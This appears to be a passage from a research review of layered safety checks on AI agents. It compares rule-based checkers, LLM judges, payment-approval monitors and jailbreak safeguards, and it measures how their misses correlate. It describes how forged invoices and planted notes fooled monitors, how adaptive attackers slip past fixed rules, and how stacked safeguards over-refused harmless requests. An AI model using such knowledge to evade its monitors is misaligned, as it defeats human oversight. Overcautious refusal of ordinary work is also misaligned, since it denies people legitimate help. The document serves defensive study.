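Yang compared fixed rules with LLM judges. The rules are part of a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), the program undoes common disguises in commands and then looks for dangerous patterns, such as deleting a home directory. It returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". A warning still lets the action run, and "review" hands the decision to a person.

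The tested version had 174 rules. Yang gave the same 1,119 proposed actions to the rules and to four judges: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The correct answer was to block 560 of the actions. The judges saw only the action itself, without the user's request or the action's written description, which Yang hid because it often named the threat.

Opus and Haiku each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5%. If their errors were independent, about 6 actions would have got past both, but 29 did. The rules missed more, 13.4%, but only 7 actions got past both the rules and Opus, close to the 8 expected by chance. So of the 59 actions Opus missed, Haiku stopped 30 and the rules stopped 52.

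These counts include "review" as a catch. The table uses a stricter rule, under which an action is missed unless a check blocked it. Layers are measured in Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers, so two independent checks count as 2.

| Checks | Layers | Harmful actions that all of them missed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Anthropic judges | 1.22–1.32 | 35–53 |
| GPT-5.5 and an Anthropic judge | 1.34–1.44 | 27–32 |
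| Rules and one judge | 1.86–2.09 | 7–14 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 19 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2.77 | 2 |

On the strict count, the median φ was 0.01 between the rules and a judge, and 0.43 between two judges. The three Anthropic judges together missed 32 harmful actions. Adding GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge would have stopped 13 of them, while adding the rules instead would have stopped 28.

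A check's miss rate can depend heavily on whether "review" counts as a catch. GPT-5.5 gave that answer for 47 of the harmful actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% with a person there to handle those cases, the lowest of any check, but 9.8% without one, which is similar to the others.

### Judges from one developer or several

GPT-5.5 seems to complement the Anthropic judges slightly better than those judges complement each other, but Yang doesn't trust the difference because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection. In that collection, the judge saw 90 actions at a time, and the model version and settings weren't recorded.

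Yang therefore added a judge from DeepSeek and logged which model answered each request. On the 431 harmful actions the DeepSeek judge assessed, pairing it with each of the other four judges counted as 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Anthropic judges. The lowest figure was for DeepSeek and GPT-5.5, which come from different companies. Yang concludes that using judges from different developers gave no measurable advantage where the records were reliable.

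That conclusion concerns judges that read the same action under the same instructions, when nobody is trying to fool a particular model. The developer seemed to matter more in the prompt injection contests, where participants aimed their attacks at specific models. Yang also never paired two copies of the same model.

According to the logs, Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches that Yang sent to Opus 5. In 36 of those 50, the log entry was the only sign of the switch. A developer who sets up a same-model or mixed-model system may not always get the model they asked for.

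### Where the rules fail

An independent check can still perform poorly. The rules missed only about 6% of harmful actions on two of Yang's three test sets, but Yang had tuned them on one of those sets and patched the gaps that the other exposed. On the third set, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas that the rules did not target, they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions, or 52.9%. The rules plus a judge beat two judges in all 12 comparisons on the set used to patch the rules, but in only one comparison on the third set.

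Yang also tested the checks on 558 risky commands that another team had written. The rules missed 431 of them, and the Anthropic judges missed between 336 and 407. Because every check missed most of the commands, their misses had to overlap a great deal. The overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' was only about midway between the level expected from independent checks and the greatest possible. The overlap between pairs of judges was much closer to the greatest possible.

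Improving the rules doesn't necessarily improve the full system, so testing the rules alone can be misleading. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through.

Even on the pooled data, Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish independence. A planned test required evidence that a miss by the judge changed the odds of a miss by the rules by less than a factor of two in either direction. After correction for multiple tests, none of the four pairs passed under both ways of counting "review". For the rules and GPT-5.5, one 90% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.31 to 10, so a strong association remains possible.

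The more serious gap is the lack of an adaptive attacker. Someone who knows the patterns can look for a harmful action that matches none of them. Fixed rules are deterministic, so an action that gets past them once will get past them every time.

A rule-based checker can miss entire types of fault. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a checker with eight rules examined records of agents' work that contained six types of fault. It caught every fault of four types and none of the other two, and it raised no false alarms. None of its rules covered the required order of tool calls or the agent's final reply. An LLM judge might notice such faults, which is one reason to use both kinds of check.

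### Comparing the action with a record

Yang's rules look only at the action's text. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tests a check that also looks up the current state of a database before an agent may change it. For example, an agent might try to cancel a booking that company policy says customers can't cancel. Many tools would carry out the request because it is correctly formed, but the check applies the policy first. The check reliably prevented a known class of forbidden changes, but it added little where the tools already enforced their own conditions.

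Payments suit this approach because a company usually has its own record of where a supplier's money should go. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve monitors that approved or rejected an agent's payments. Each monitor paired one of four small open-weight models with one of three sources to check the payment against: the invoice e-mail, the company's vendor record or the supplier's web portal. Every monitor also read the agent's written justification.

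Every attack that reliably got monitors to approve a fraud came through one of the sources and fooled only monitors that read that source. Different models failed together when they read the same forged invoice, but copies of one model that read other sources did not. This follows partly from the design, since a monitor that never sees the forged invoice can't fall for it. More informatively, attacks through the agent's justification, which every monitor read, never got the targeted monitor to approve more than 8.3% of the frauds Zanolini used to develop them.

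A subagent on the orchestrator's own model could therefore be a useful second check if it compares the supplier's details with the company's records.

Zanolini's monitors were easier to mislead into blocking correct payments than into approving fraudulent ones. Planted notes made the small models and DeepSeek-V3.2 block correct payments, whatever source they read. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon ignored the notes in all but one case. In the worst attack, the only small-model monitors still approving correct payments all read the same source. If an attacker forged that source, those monitors could approve a fraud, so no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could both stop every fraud and pass every correct payment.

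Adding a thirteenth monitor solved this, but only for the attacks that Zanolini tried, which used synthetic payments. The monitor was an ordinary program that compared the payment's fields with the vendor record, so a persuasive note could not fool it, though a forged record still could.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied attackers who did adapt. They put seven safeguards around one model and expected the shared model to make them fail together. Two filter unusual text, and two classify requests using the protected model's internal computations. The others are a separate guard model that judges requests and answers, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several altered copies of a request and uses the majority result.

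The protected models were Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, both from 2023 and very small by current standards. Each was tested on 100 harmful requests. The results may not carry over to today's leading models, and they concern jailbreaks, not prompt injections or messages between agents.

Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that earlier work tended to mix up. The last column applies them to the supplier example.

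| Question | Test | For an orchestrator and its subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Are the same harmful requests reachable past each safeguard? | Attack each safeguard separately, with texts made for it | Could an attacker get each agent to send the contracts, using a different text for each? |
| Do two safeguards fail on the same input? | Give both the same text | Does one text fool both agents? |
| What gets past the assembled stack? | Attack all the safeguards at once | Do the contracts leave the company? |

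An answer to one question doesn't settle the others. An attacker might be able to get the same requests past each of two safeguards even if no single text gets past both. Only the answer to the second question gives the φ in the joint-miss formula, and the assembled stack can still behave differently.

For the fifteen pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack three times on the unprotected Vicuna, and the outcomes of pairs of runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates. An attack tends to succeed on the same requests each time, even without safeguards, and the experiment couldn't detect any shared weakness in the safeguards beyond that.

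Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same 800 attack texts to every safeguard. One text filter and one classifier had a φ of 1.00 because neither blocked any of the texts. Four of the seven safeguards let the unprotected model's answer through almost every time. A tester who calculated φ without running the unprotected model could mistake two inactive checks for two checks with a common flaw.

Without the guard model, attacks got past the other six safeguards combined 57% of the time. The predicted rate was 47%, the share of requests that had beaten all six when each was attacked separately. The best of the six alone let through 65%, so combining them lowered the rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled did better than its stronger member.

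The guard model alone cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, and all seven checks together cut it to 2%. But a second type of attack got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

### Shared weights or hard cases?

The 0.62 baseline matters for same-model systems because two checks that share no weights can still miss the same attacks if some harmful actions look harmless to every reader.

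Suppose that 50 of 1,000 harmful actions look harmless to everyone, so two unrelated judges both miss them. Each judge also misses 50 of the remaining 950 at random, for an overall miss rate of 10%. Both judges then miss the same 53 or so actions, compared with 10 if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.47, slightly higher than the 0.43 that Yang measured for Opus and Haiku when "review" counts as a catch. Actions that look harmless to everyone could therefore produce a correlation of this size on their own.

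Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated how much of the association comes from difficulty, which they measured by how often each harmful request had succeeded against the unprotected model. After they controlled for it, the average φ among the fifteen pairs without the guard fell from 0.59 to 0.17 on Vicuna, so difficulty explained 71% of the association. On Llama 2, which is harder to attack, it explained only 34%, so the share varies between models.

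Yang tried the same for pairs of judges and got shares between 32% and 62%, depending on which other checks measured difficulty and how "review" was counted. Yang warns against treating the rest as proof of a shared mechanism.

Larger panels show the same overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine of its judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which independent errors would produce on less than one item in total. The study summarises the panel as an effective number of votes:

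effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and an average φ of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. This is a different measure from Yang's layer count. Hard items aren't the whole explanation here. About half of the errors that all nine judges shared came from answering "contradiction" too readily, which looks more like a common habit.

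Models may sometimes share errors because the test itself is flawed. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three LLM judges each repeated at least 80 of 84 errors that the decision system Jev had made with high confidence. One possible reason is that the written criterion points clearly to one answer while the human label gives another, so every careful reader makes the same "error". Choosing only confident errors probably increased the overlap, since the text seems clearest in those cases.

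The right remedy depends on why a check missed an attack. A different model may catch a harmful action that falls in the first model's blind spot, but if nothing in the action's text shows that it is harmful, the checker needs new information. If two copies of one model miss the same attacks more often than two different, equally strong models do, the extra overlap is evidence of something the copies share.

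### False alarms add up

Any check in a stack can also raise a false alarm, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how often this happens with 100 harmless requests. Vicuna refused 8% of them without any safeguard and 8% to 39% with one safeguard. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, 60% of the requests were refused with at least one of them. The assembled stack refused 83%.

The gap consists of 23 requests that no safeguard refused on its own. The system prompt that encourages refusal and the majority method both change how the model answers, and Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to these safeguards acting together. The stack refused all but two of a further 400 harmless requests.

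Correlation is an advantage here because safeguards that make the same mistakes block fewer harmless requests in total. If the safeguards had refused harmless requests independently, the prediction would have been 81%, not 60%. Diversity that stops more attacks can therefore also block more legitimate work. In Yang's data, the rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised false alarms on 17 of 246 harmless actions, with 6 in common, so using both would flag 28. The other four judges each shared at most one false alarm with the rules, so almost all of their false alarms would add to the total.

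The drawbacks of stacking checks aren't always this large. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defenses together on an agent's memory, using ordinary conversations without attacks. The defenses didn't measurably reduce the accuracy of the agent's answers, and they increased token use by 4.5%. But two of the four never raised an alarm, and another blocked only 9 of 2,250 conversation turns, so there was little interference to accumulate. The fourth withheld at least one memory from 15% of questions, and a blind review found only 2 of 50 of its decisions justified. The paper also cites a prompt-injection detector whose false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

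A developer can also reduce false alarms by changing the rule for combining the checks' verdicts. Zanolini's best alternative to unanimous approval let a payment through once monitors that read at least two different sources had approved it. On new data that included notes designed to get correct payments rejected, this rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted approvals blocked 7.4% and was no better at stopping fraud.
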